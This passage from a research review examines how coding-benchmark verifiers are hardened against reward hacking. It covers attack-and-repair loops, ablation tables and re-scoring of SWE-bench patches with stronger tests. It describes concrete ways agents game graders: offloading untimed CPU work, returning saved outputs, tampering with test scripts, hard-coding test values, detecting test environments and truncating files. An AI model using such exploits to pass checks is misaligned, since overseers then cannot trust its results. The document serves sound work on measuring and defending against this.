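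The first three repairs kept the submission away from the reference, and the last two made the verifier measure the same work it checked. The fourth repair, checking every output, was of little use until the fifth stopped the submission from returning a saved copy.

All five repairs passed a replay of every stored solution and a test by a fresh solver. The next three attacks failed, and the loop recorded the task as robust. Opus 5 then found another exploit. The verifier timed only the work done on the GPU, and Opus 5's submission did the real computation on the CPU. The fixers had made sure that every timed run gave a correct answer, but they hadn't made sure that the timer covered all the work.

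The process-management task from SETA turned out better. Its last repairs added checks on how each worker process behaved, then prevented the submission from altering the original worker scripts. Opus 5, given the code, had beaten the isolated verifier in all three attempts. It failed in all three attempts against the hardened verifier, which still accepted all three of its honest solutions.

### What each part of the method contributes

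Zeng and colleagues removed the parts one at a time on Terminal Bench to find out which ones matter. The table gives the share of Opus 5's attempts that the final verifiers accepted, and the estimated hardening cost per task.

| Version of the loop | Honest | Unhinted attacks | Hinted attacks | Attacks with the code | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | $1.45 |
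| Loop's attacker can't read the verifier | 93.8% | 25.8% | 15.7% | 91.2% | $0.54 |
| List of transferred files frozen | 93.8% | 24.2% | 14.1% | 86.6% | $1.00 |
| No isolation | 91.2% | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% | $1.28 |
| No replay of stored solutions | 87.6% | 9.5% | 4.9% | 65.7% | $0.95 |
| No fresh solver | 91.5% | 9.8% | 5.2% | 73.2% | $0.80 |
| No patch review | 93.5% | 13.7% | 7.8% | 66.3% | $0.92 |
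| No validation gates | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% | $2.08 |

A loop whose attacker couldn't read the verifier improved little on isolation alone. Its unhinted rate reached 24.2% by round 5 and didn't improve afterwards, as one would expect if the attacker had stopped finding new attacks and most tasks had left the loop. Blind attacks therefore save resources largely by ending the loop too soon.

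Without isolation, 15 rounds of repair left the verifiers more exposed to both unhinted and hinted attacks than isolation alone did. The hinted rate was 82.0%, far worse than the 18.3% achieved with isolation before any repairs. This is consistent with June's disappointing results against tampering and suggests that the shared container was a large part of the problem.

Removing all the validation gates hurt honest work the most. The honest solve rate dropped to 71.2%, and most of that drop had occurred after two rounds, when the rate was 74.8%. The failures were again concentrated in particular tasks. Opus 5 failed all three honest attempts on 27 of the 102 tasks and passed 97% of its attempts on the other 75. The repairs had made about a quarter of the tasks practically impossible, rather than making the tests slightly too strict everywhere.

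A verifier that rejects all honest work probably rejects most exploits too, which may partly explain why attacks with the code had their lowest success rate in the table, 57.5%, against the loop without gates. If none of the 27 broken verifiers could be exploited, the 66 tasks that Opus 5 exploited were all among the 75 still solvable, or 88% of them. With the gates, it exploited at most 73 of the 100 tasks it could solve honestly. The loop without gates was therefore probably less secure on tasks that are still usable.

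No single gate was responsible for preventing this damage. Removing the replay of stored solutions lowered honest solves by about 4 points, and removing the fresh solver or the patch review caused no measurable drop. The gates evidently overlap. The fresh solver caught repairs that the replay had missed, as in the image-classifier task, but such cases were too rare to show up in the average.

Removing the fresh solver raised the success rate of attacks with the code from 63.1% to 73.2%, which is puzzling because the solver is a gate and can only refuse repairs. Zeng and colleagues give one final result for each configuration, so the increase may be due to chance. If so, differences of a few points elsewhere in the table mean little.

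### What the costs leave out

Hardening cost $153 for Terminal Bench ($1.45 per task), $256 for SETA ($1.65 per task) and $234 for KernelBench ($4.42 per task). That is far less than paying an engineer to study each verifier, but the totals leave out unmetered calls for judging attacks, reviewing patches and writing summaries, as well as the earlier work of preparing the tasks.

The ablation table gives a reason not to compare these costs too closely. Removing patch review appears to save $0.53 per task, but the totals already exclude the review calls, so the saving must come from something else, such as fewer rejected repairs and repeated attempts, or chance. Price changes may also affect the comparison, because Zeng and colleagues used the prices recorded during each run. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80% cut in Luna's price on 30 July,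 so the same run would have cost five times as much the day before.

### A model as judge

All the attack success rates depend on how Sol classified rewarded attempts, including those from its own attacks. The rates are too low if it labeled exploits as honest solutions, and too high if it labeled honest solutions as exploits.

Two other studies give very different impressions of how reliable such judgements are. *BenchShield* (2026) reports a test in which a model had to label 40 recorded attempts as exploits or legitimate work. The model was given the task, the agent's actions and the result, but no evidence of how the reward was produced. It was right only 36.4% of the time, which is worse than chance. The judge in Zeng and colleagues' loop also receives the end of the verifier's log, but not the verifier's code. *BenchShield* lists the grader's code among the evidence needed to tell whether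 an attempt really reached the reward.

In *BAITBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged whether agents had taken planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and they agreed on 93.6% of runs. However, two models can agree and both be wrong. On 25 cases with clear human labels, drawn mostly from the hard ones, each model matched the label 19 times. The models agreed with each other on 23 of these cases, and the human label differed from theirs in 5 of the 23.

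Judging errors are unlikely to explain the largest effects, such as a fall from 85.5% to zero on KernelBench. They matter more for differences of a few points. They may also matter more for hardened verifiers in general, because the exploits that survive repair may look more like real solutions. A human check of a random sample from each stage would show whether the judge's error rate changed.

### Attackers on instruction and models in training

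Zeng and colleagues did not train a model on the hardened tasks, leaving that to future work. Their attackers had instructions to cheat and three attempts per task. A model in training has no such instructions, so it may begin by exploiting far fewer tasks than these attackers did. But it can attempt each task many more times, and training makes any exploit that earns a reward more likely. Of the 102 hardened Terminal Bench verifiers, 18 accepted at least one of Opus 5's three unhinted attacks. A model trained on these tasks would most obviously learn reward hacking from those 18, even if the other 84 were sound.

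## Re-scoring submitted solutions with tests built from wrong ones

Public leaderboards keep agents' submitted solutions, including thousands that passed a benchmark's tests. Researchers can write stronger tests and run them on those solutions. The agents that wrote the solutions were presumably trying to do the tasks, unlike the attackers in the June and October experiments. If a solution passed the old tests but fails a fair new one, the old tests were too weak.

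EvalPlus re-scored solutions with extra tests in 2023. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that it gave HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, 80 times as many tests. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that pass rates fell by 15–20% as a result. UTBoost, which shares two authors with *SWE-ABS*, added tests to the repair tasks of SWE-bench in 2025. It writes them from the issue and the surrounding code, and uses agents' patches to find weaknesses.

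More recent methods have a model write plausible wrong solutions, then write tests to catch them. This is mutation testing with a language model in place of fixed edits. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes Automated Compliance Hardener, a tool that uses this idea to protect Meta's production code. Li and colleagues point out that Meta's engineers specify the kinds of fault the tool should look for. That suits a company that knows which failures it wants to prevent, but benchmark maintainers rarely know in advance how agents will go wrong.

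### How SWE-ABS builds its tests

SWE-ABS starts with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python repair tasks that professional developers had screened. In the first stage, a language model reads the issue, the gold patch and the original tests, and writes more tests. It then finds any new tests that depend on details specific to the gold patch, such as the exact wording of an error message, and makes those tests more general. In an Astropy task, one new test required an exact message about missing columns. The revised test checks only for a few key words and the column names.

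Next, the method finds the lines in the patched function or class that affect the patch or depend on it. A coverage tool shows which of these lines the existing tests don't run, and the model writes tests that run them.

A test can run a line without noticing that the result is wrong. In the second stage, the model therefore writes up to two variants of the gold patch per task, each meant to contain a subtle mistake that the original tests miss. Three language models vote on whether a variant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves like the gold patch. Two outcomes call for a change to the tests:

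- If a wrong variant passes all the tests written so far, the model adds a test that the variant fails and the gold patch passes.
- If a correct variant fails, the model loosens the tests responsible so that both the variant and the gold patch pass.

One task, for example, was to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The password goes in an environment variable, which can only hold text, so the gold patch converts it to text first. The original tests used only text passwords, so 25 submitted patches that left out the conversion passed. They fail the new test, which uses a whole number as the password.

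It is debatable whether that makes them wrong. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text, and many programmers wouldn't think of them. But the gold patch handles them, and a patch without the conversion crashes. Much of the disagreement about how many passing solutions are wrong comes from cases like this, where the gold patch does something sensible that the issue doesn't mention.

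Loosening the tests should help with such cases, but it relies on correct variants that the model produces only when it fails to write a wrong one as instructed. In a task from the plotting library Matplotlib, the model wrote that it had changed how grid lines work, but its variant differed from the gold patch only in a missing comment. Any test that accepts the gold patch will also accept this variant, so the variant can't reveal a test that is too strict. A better check would use correct solutions that take a different approach, like those from the fresh solver in the attack-and-repair loop.

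### One in five passing patches failed

Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), spread across 251 of the 500 tasks. UTBoost's tests rejected 105 patches, on only 10 tasks. Under the new tests, the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

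OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so these scores are now historical. SWE-bench Pro covers several programming languages and is harder, with agents solving far fewer of its tasks, but its tests can also be weak. In a sample of 150 tasks, the new tests rejected previously accepted patches on 97.

The wrong variants contributed less than one might expect.

| Tests used | Tasks with a newly rejected patch | Average fall in score |
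|---|---|---|
| First draft of new tests | 190 | 10.3 points |
| With tests for lines that nothing ran | 198 | 11.3 points |
| With tests built from wrong variants | 251 | 14.6 points |

About 70% of the fall in scores came from the first draft of the tests, which a capable model wrote with the gold patch in view, before it had written any wrong variants. The variants exposed weaknesses on another 53 tasks, many more than the coverage tool did.

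### How many of the rejections are mistakes

Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 tasks with tests that required something peculiar to the gold patch. In one of these tasks, the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying certain data. The gold patch fixed the crash and also happened to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters. A new test required that limit, so it would have rejected a patch that fixed the crash but allowed longer text.

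The team corrected these tests before calculating the headline figures, so the method behind the 19.8% was not fully automatic. They describe the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but that is the share of tasks with an unfair test. The share of correct patches that the tests reject could be higher or lower.

Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the count to 1,683 rejected patches on 206 tasks, or 15.2% of all passing patches. After the corrections, the tests for 45 of the 53 tasks still rejected 501 patches, an average of 11 per task, compared with 8 per task elsewhere. These tasks may have had unusually weak tests to begin with, or some of the corrected tests may still be too strict, so the lower figure seems safer to quote.

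The appendices describe two more checks by people, but neither measures how often the tests reject correct patches. In the first, people and the language models agreed on whether a variant behaved like the gold patch for 98 of 100 sampled variants. This supports the way the variants were sorted, but it doesn't show that the tests are fair. In the second, the authors sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error and found 47 with faulty logic and 35 with incomplete fixes. They had no category for correct patches, so they couldn't have estimated false rejects this way.

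### The same submissions under different tests

Li and colleagues strengthened the tests for the same 500 tasks with a method called Probe. It creates wrong variants either by applying one of 32 standard edits, such as reversing a comparison or skipping a loop, or by asking a language model for a plausible mistake. The standard edits produced variants that passed the original tests on 50 tasks, while the model did so on 380. Together, they produced such variants on 385 tasks, or 77%.

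That figure may be too high, because some of the variants may be correct. The team produced usable new tests for only 211 tasks, or 42%. For the other 174, a variant passes but no test shows that its behaviour is wrong.

Probe keeps a test only if the gold patch passes it and at least one surviving variant fails it. Rewritten versions of the gold patch must also pass, such as ones with different variable names or with a `for` loop turned into a `while` loop. A language model then screens out tests that seem specific to the gold patch. These checks cut 1,316 candidate tests to 1,014.

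Rewriting the gold patch catches tests that depend on how the patch is written, but not tests that require unnecessary behaviour. Every rewrite of the pytest patch still shortens the text to 42 characters, so the unfair test would accept them all. Only the language model screening could catch that test.

Probe's tests lowered the scores of the ten best agents by 4.2 to 9.0 points, or 6.6 on average. Yu and colleagues tested several of the same submissions, and both teams ran UTBoost as a comparison. The table shows the percentage of the 500 tasks solved under each set of tests by each of the five submissions for which both teams list UTBoost scores.

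| Submission | Original | UTBoost (Yu and colleagues) | UTBoost (Li and colleagues) | Probe | SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8 | 77.8 | 75.6 | 72.4 | 62.2 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4 | 76.8 | 75.4 | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8 | 75.6 | 73.4 | 68.8 | 61.2 |
| EPAM AI with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8 | 76.2 | 74.6 | 69.4 | 63.8 |
| ACoder | 76.4 | 75.8 | 74.6 | 69.0 | 61.8 |

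None of these columns gives a submission's true score. For the TRAE submission in the first row, SWE-ABS rejected at least 51 patches that Probe accepted. Probe ranks this submission above live-SWE-agent, but SWE-ABS ranks it below. SWE-ABS used a larger model (GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini) and may have found more mistakes. But Probe keeps only tests that catch a known wrong variant, while SWE-ABS also keeps tests from its first stage that catch none, and some of those may be unfair. Settling this would require examining the patches on which the two methods disagree.

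Probe and UTBoost also rejected mostly different patches. In Li and colleagues' comparison, Probe rejected 329 and UTBoost rejected 129, but only 14 patches were on both lists. Choosing the same numbers at random from the 3,851 patches that originally passed would have put about 11 on both. The methods may well complement each other, as Li and colleagues conclude, but the overlap is too close to chance for either method's results to confirm the other's.

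The best evidence that Probe's rejections are fair is a manual check of 66 rejected patches by two of the authors. They report that all 66 were wrong, although a later passage mentions one ambiguous case. Many fixed the symptom in the issue but broke something downstream. For example, one Django issue asked for a change in how `escape()` writes special characters. Another function, `urlize()`, reads that output, so an agent that changed only `escape()` broke `urlize()`. The original tests checked only `escape()`, but a new test runs the two functions together and catches the mistake.

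All these methods re-run only patches that passed the original tests, so scores can only fall. OpenAI found that some of the original tests reject correct patches. Those patches still count as failures in the new scores, and the new tests may wrongly reject more.

### Tests written after reading the solution

SWE-ABS and Probe rely on guesses about how agents will go wrong. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead have a model read each passing solution, look for requirements it might violate, and write tests for those. A test counts against the solution only if the gold patch passes it and the solution fails it. A second model then rereads the task's instructions and discards any test of behaviour they don't require. This model is not allowed to use the gold patch to decide what the task requires, which should protect solutions that differ from the gold patch in harmless ways.

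The team applied this to 4,487 passing solutions from five benchmarks and rejected 1,545 of them, or 34.4%.

| Benchmark | Passing solutions | Rejected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |

The average mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied 80% of the rejected solutions. Its makers wrote the tests from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from existing projects, so its high rate is disappointing. Some of the rejected solutions were outright exploits. One task required a compressed file to be smaller than another, and the test compared only their lengths. One solution cut off the end of the file, which made it shorter but unreadable.

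On SWE-bench Verified, TestJack rejected 7.6% of passing solutions, compared with 19.8% for SWE-ABS. The two sets of solutions were different. Yao and colleagues used two attempts per task by GPT-5.6 Sol, which is much newer than the models on the old leaderboard and may make fewer mistakes. The rule that a test must follow from the task's instructions probably lowers TestJack's figure too. The Django patches without a text conversion might well pass under that rule.

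Reading every solution is expensive, so the team also tried a cheaper version on DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon. A model first writes tests from the task alone. It then reads up to three randomly chosen solutions per task and runs all the resulting tests on the other solutions. The next table compares this version with SWE-ABS, which the team ran on the same 2,931 passing solutions. The last column gives the share of rejected solutions that the full audit also rejected.

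| Method | Solutions rejected | Share of all passing solutions | Full audit agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-ABS | 248 | 8.5% | 50.4% |
| TestJack, tests from the task alone | 345 | 11.8% | 49.3% |
| TestJack, cheaper version | 1,863 | 63.6% | 49.2% |

Tests written without seeing any solutions found little, but reading even a few helped a lot. The attack-and-repair loop also works better when its fixer sees an actual exploit. The comparison favours TestJack, though, because TestJack's own full audit determines which rejections count as confirmed.

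The last column is worrying for anyone who wants to reuse a test, because a new test that correctly catches a mistake in one solution may wrongly fail another. Each shared test had passed on the gold patch, caught a mistake in one solution and passed the second model's check. When the team ran the shared tests on other solutions, about half of the solutions that failed had no confirmed fault in their own audits. Either the audits missed many mistakes or the tests were too strict for solutions that took another approach. Yao and colleagues mainly blame vague instructions, which leave it unclear whether some behaviour is required.

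### Solutions by people

Contest programming gives researchers a better way to check their tests, because each problem has many accepted solutions. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined 20,375 programs that people had submitted to the contest site AtCoder and that had passed its official tests. For each of 106 problems, a coding agent read the problem and one correct solution, then wrote up to 50 test inputs. The agent did not see the official tests or the programs being examined.

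One agent, running on GPT-5.4, showed that 589 accepted programs (2.9%) were wrong. Five agents together found 906 (4.4%). A person reviewed a sample of 203 of these findings and overturned none.

A contest problem specifies which inputs are legal, and a solution may do anything on the others. For each problem, a language model wrote a program to check inputs against those rules. The team then dropped 1,094 solutions from the count because they had failed only on illegal inputs. Without this check, more than half of the supposed mistakes would have been false alarms.

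The team also checked the expected answers, which came from eight accepted solutions, against the answers of 80 others. In 125 cases, most of the 80 gave the same answer as the program that had supposedly failed, so the team withdrew the finding. All but two of these cases came from a single problem. A repair task usually has only one gold patch, so a similar mistake there could easily go unnoticed.

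It makes sense to add new tests to the old ones rather than replace them, because the old tests catch some mistakes that the new ones miss. On programs that AtCoder had originally rejected, the official tests caught 93.6% of the mistakes, and the five agents' tests caught between 91.9% and 93.2%. The official tests caught 1,136 wrong programs that the GPT-5.4 agent's tests missed.

### Nobody attacked the strengthened tests

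All these studies show that the old tests accepted wrong solutions, though they disagree about how many. They can't show that the new tests would withstand an attack, because agents and people wrote the solutions before those tests existed and so weren't trying to get past them.

The stored solutions are therefore a fair sample for judging the old tests but a poor one for judging the new tests. They came from agents whose developers wanted high scores on the old tests, and the models may have learned from similar tests in training. The new tests only had to catch mistakes that hadn't been adapted to them. If a developer used the new tests as a reward, the model would start to favour whatever mistakes they still miss.

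For example, if the new Django test tries only a whole number as the password, a patch that converts only whole numbers will pass. SWE-ABS also changes only the test code, so it does not stop a submission from tampering with the program that runs the tests; preventing that requires isolation.

SWE-ABS and Probe include a mild form of attack, since a model writes wrong variants that pass the original tests. But neither method then searches for wrong variants that pass the strengthened tests. Doing so would take little extra work and would at least show how many tasks still accept a wrong variant.

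The closest evidence comes from Terminal Bench, where Zeng and colleagues found that verifiers repaired only once let through more new attacks than verifiers from the full loop. The tasks were different and the attacker was told to cheat, so the result doesn't carry over directly to SWE-bench. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that one round of new tests will hold up against a model that is trying to pass them, even if those tests reject many old solutions.

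## Execution checks: whether repairs block the exploit and accept correct solutions

After a model writes a test to block an exploit, another model can read the test to judge whether it works, but running it on the exploit and on a correct solution is more reliable. In the June 2026 version of the paper, Rajan relied on a model's reading and reported that 9 of 11 tasks had been repaired. For the November version, Rajan ran the tests and confirmed only one repair.

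### Two programs and two required results

Let g be the reference solution, e a known exploit and t a new test. Under the November criterion, t counts as a repair only if

t(g) = pass and t(e) = fail,

and both results must come from running the code. If t fails on g, the test is broken or demands something that even the reference doesn't do. If t passes on e, the exploit still works.

The validation gates in the June and October loops mostly check that the repaired verifier accepts correct solutions. They rely on the next attack to test whether the repair blocks the exploit, which is reasonable in a loop because that attack follows soon. If a procedure repairs a verifier only once, nothing but a direct check would reveal that the old exploit still passes.

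The criterion is a minimum requirement, since it involves only two programs. It also assumes that e is wrong. If e behaves exactly like g, no behavioural test can pass on one and fail on the other. This problem affected several of Rajan's figures.

### Attackers that submitted the correct fix

For the original audit, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote up to three patches for each of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with instructions to pass the existing tests with an incorrect fix. 25 patches across 14 tasks passed, and the June version counted all 14 tasks as hackable (28.5%).

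In November, Rajan compared the 25 patches with the gold patches. Five made the same changes, and two more behaved the same when run. On three tasks, the only patches that had passed were among these seven. Removing those tasks leaves 11 of 49, or 22.4%.

Rajan also read the 25 patches and labelled 11 as genuine exploits and 7 as borderline. Most of the genuine ones hard-coded a name or value from the tests, and one checked whether it was running inside a particular test. Three of the borderline patches fix `escape()` but break `urlize()`, which Li and colleagues counted as plainly wrong. If only genuine exploits count, the number of hackable tasks falls to 8, or 16%.

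A stronger attacker changes the figure much more than these choices do. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the hackable share was 57.8%. (No whole number out of 49 gives that percentage, so a few tasks were presumably dropped from the count; 26 of 45 would fit.) The June figure was too high because it included correct patches, but it was far too low as a measure of what a current model could exploit.

Even in a run where the attacker could not see the reference solution, 28 of the 91 passing "exploits" (31%) were still that solution. Some of these fixes are only a line or two long, so a model might arrive at the obvious correct answer on its own. It may also remember the answer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) tested what models recall about the benchmark. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 wrote out the gold patch for a Django task about logging in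 without a username. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled the lines that the gold patch changes in an Astropy task about table columns. Sonnet 4 had returned the gold patch for both of these tasks when Rajan asked it for a wrong one.

The same problem appears in R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks. The June version reported that 4 of 16 tasks were hackable, but the later labels indicate that both passing patches for one of the four, a pandas task, do the same thing as the reference. These labels are weaker evidence because they rely on the attacker's description of its strategy.

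The 49 tasks are also a narrow sample. Every task on which a patch passed comes from Astropy or Django, while SWE-bench Verified draws on 12 projects. The comparison between attackers is more informative than either rate alone because it uses nearly the same tasks for both.

### How the first version came to report nine repairs

Rajan's repair procedure started with 11 tasks. One model wrote tests, and another read each test and judged whether it would block the exploit. In the first run, that judgement was the only check, and the procedure reported 10 of the 11 as repaired.

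Rajan then ran a sample of eight tests that the judge had approved. Six failed on the gold patch, one worked as intended, and one could not run in its test file. The six had ordinary bugs. One asserted the opposite of what `escape()` does, and another crashed because it supplied the same argument twice. The judge had assessed what the tests were meant to check and missed that they didn't check it.

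The next version of the procedure ran every test on the gold patch before sending the test to the judge. Of 105 tests with a clear result, the gold patch failed 65, which the procedure discarded. It then requested new tests and eventually reported 9 of 11 tasks as repaired.

This settled only the first half of the criterion. For the second half, whether the test blocks the exploit, the procedure still took a majority vote of three readings by the judge and never ran a test on the exploit. When Rajan ran the tests on the exploits for the November version, the results could confirm or refute 61 of the judge's verdicts that a test blocks an exploit. The judge was right in 31 of them (51%). With so few verdicts, the 95% interval is about 39% to 63%, but even the upper end is too low to approve repairs on the judge's verdict alone.

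Some targets were copies of the gold patch, which no valid test could block. In the first run, the one task without a reported repair had such a copy as its target. In the second run, two of the nine tasks reported as repaired had only copies as targets, and the judge had accepted tests that supposedly blocked them. Leaving those two out gives seven, the number of repairs reported in the November version, and execution confirmed one of the seven.

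One in seven is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 51%, but it is still incompatible with the June claim of 9 in 11. The June version also compared several variants of the procedure and found, for example, that asking for more tests worked as well as asking for different kinds of test. Those comparisons used the same judge to count repairs, so they mostly show which tests the judge would accept.

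### Tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes

The later attempt went much better. SWE-smith is a large collection of repair tasks, most of them made by introducing bugs into working code. Its training data includes wrong fixes that pass the tests. Rajan identified 324 of these and, for 290 of them (90%), produced tests that passed on the reference solution and failed on the wrong fix, with both results confirmed by running the tests.

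The higher success rate probably has two causes. First, this procedure could discard a test that didn't block the wrong fix, whereas the earlier one might have accepted it. Second, the wrong fixes were easier to block because Rajan had found them by running them beside the reference and looking for differences. A test can require the reference's result on an input where the two programs are known to differ. The original repair procedure had no such input and relied on guesses about where the programs might differ.

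The 290 tests depend on the fixes having been correctly judged wrong, and models made most of those judgments. The same data includes the 15 patches mentioned earlier that followed the issue more closely than the gold patch. A test built from the gold patch's output would reject such a patch and still satisfy both halves of the criterion, so running the tests can't correct a mistaken label.

### Weak graders that attacks miss

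An attack can fail because the attacker can't get close to a correct answer, even if the grader is too lenient. Suppose a task asks for a number that takes a long calculation, and the grader accepts anything within 50% of the correct value. An attacker that can't do the calculation may guess a number that is off by a factor of ten and be rejected, even though the grader would accept an answer that is 30% too high.

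Rajan therefore also tried corrupting correct outputs. Among 40 graders, this revealed five loose ones that the attacks had missed. The method resembles mutation testing, but changes the output instead of the program, and it has similar limits. It finds graders that accept wrong answers close to the correct one, but it wouldn't find a grader that a submission could tamper with, and many attackers try tampering first. A developer would benefit from using both methods, especially since corrupting a known answer takes little compute.

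Rajan also attacked tasks from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which 23 engineers had already spent 404 hours repairing. The benchmark's team had also hardened every verifier. Of the 100 tasks Rajan sampled, 23 were still hackable. The 95% interval is about 16% to 32%, so about 100 to 210 of the 642 tasks may be affected. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the benchmark, according to its makers. Some of those solutions could be wrong, though Rajan's result doesn't show that any are.

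Rajan is the paper's only author and models supplied most of the labels, so one kind of misjudgement could affect several figures. The safest results are those that need no interpretation, such as whether a test fails on the gold patch. Readers can check these using the patches and records from the original audit, which are in the repository. The count of 23 tasks depends more on judgement, because someone must decide whether a passing patch fails to do what the task asks.

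### Tests that accept the reference and reject other correct fixes

Rajan's criterion uses one correct program. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an average of 45 correct and 89 wrong patches per task across 619 tasks. The tasks come from SWE-bench Pro, DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. For each task, a coding agent writes a set of tests, which the researchers run on the faulty program, the reference and all the collected patches.

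The next table shows the results for five of the models. A test set passes the reference check if the faulty program fails its tests and the reference passes them. The last column gives the share of tasks on which the test set passes that check, rejects every wrong patch and accepts every correct one.

| Model writing the tests | Passes the reference check | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Everything right |
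|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 82.5% | 49.4% | 4.5% |

The best result in the last column, 9.21%, is less bad than it sounds because the tests must judge every patch for a task correctly. Tests that judged each patch correctly 99% of the time, independently, would manage this on only about 26% of tasks. The low acceptance rate for correct patches is more worrying, and measuring only rejected exploits would miss it. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected the most wrong patches but accepted only half of the correct ones. On the DeepSWE tasks, they rejected 97% of wrong patches and accepted 34% of correct ones.

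Many of the test sets fail the reference check, and a hardening loop would discard them. But more than half of those that pass still fail to accept at least one correct patch, though a few may have timed out instead of rejecting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests passed the check on 59.3% of tasks and accepted every correct patch on only 28.6%, so at most 48% of the test sets that passed accepted every correct patch. The same calculation gives at most 47% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 46% for Claude Opus 5. These results are good evidence for the "solution narrowing" that Zhong and colleagues saw on KernelBench.

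A fixer in a hardening loop may well do better than these agents. It can read the reference solution and has a particular exploit to block, while they had to work out the whole requirement from the issue. Lu and colleagues also removed tasks on which their panel of models consistently passed the reference check, so the remaining tasks are harder than average.

Correctness is uncertain here too, because Lu and colleagues label a patch correct if it passes the official tests. They used a language model and a manual review to exclude tasks with poor official tests, but some disagreements between the generated and official tests remain hard to settle. In one task, the Caddy web server failed to start when its configuration listed several default addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so they accepted a patch labelled wrong. They also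 required an error when the list was empty, which the official tests don't, so they rejected a patch labelled correct. The issue mentions neither the order nor the empty list. Both results count as errors by the generated tests, although only the rejection was clearly unfair.

### When generated tests guide the repair of code

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra et al., 2025) measured the opposite error, in which generated tests accept wrong code. A model wrote a patch and a test for each of 449 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the official tests then checked the patches. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated tests, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the official ones. With GPT-4o, the share was 33.0%. Both models are old, so the rates are probably out of date.

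The revision step is more relevant to hardening. When a patch failed the generated test, the model could revise the patch, the test or both, up to 15 times. With Claude, 22 more patches passed after revision, but 14 of them (64%) were wrong, almost three times the proportion among the patches that passed originally. In one Django task, the generated test contained a single example of how to display stored data. The revised patch handled that example but displayed nothing for values that couldn't be converted, a case the official tests check.

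Hiding the test and telling the model only whether it had passed didn't solve the problem, since 13 of 18 new passes were wrong. A model can evidently fit its code to a test without reading it, and one would expect the same in reinforcement learning.

Ahmed and colleagues also let the models see the official tests for the requested change. Claude's patches then passed those tests on 223 tasks, but 13 of those patches (5.8%) broke other behaviour that the project's older tests check. A repair to a verifier should therefore keep the old tests, even if the new ones describe the requested behaviour more accurately.

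### Tests that were too strict before any repair

Some benchmark tests reject correct solutions even before they are hardened. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the audited tasks (about 82, or 16% of the benchmark). The audit chose tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the benchmark's other 362 tasks.

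In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention. For example, one set of tests for the code checker pylint imports a function, `get_annotation`, that isn't named in the description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality beyond what was described. A task for the mathematics library SymPy describes one problem, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

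Tests like these favor a model that remembers the original fix, and can therefore supply the required name, over an equally good programmer who hasn't seen it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests needed a parameter that the description didn't require, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. In training, a repair that fits the gold patch too closely could similarly reward a model for recalling the patch.

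OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and engineers in a separate review found 249 (34.1%). The faults include tests that check too little and tests that demand too much. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents and researcher did so in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so both totals may be too low.

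In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked for overly strict tests without relying on engineers. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests and judged whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. A task counted as too strict only if both answered no. On tasks held out to check the method, they flagged 89% of those that people had found too strict and 4% of those known to be fair. The 4% may be too low, because at least 90% of the leading agents had solved each of the fair tasks, and harder tasks may be more difficult to judge.

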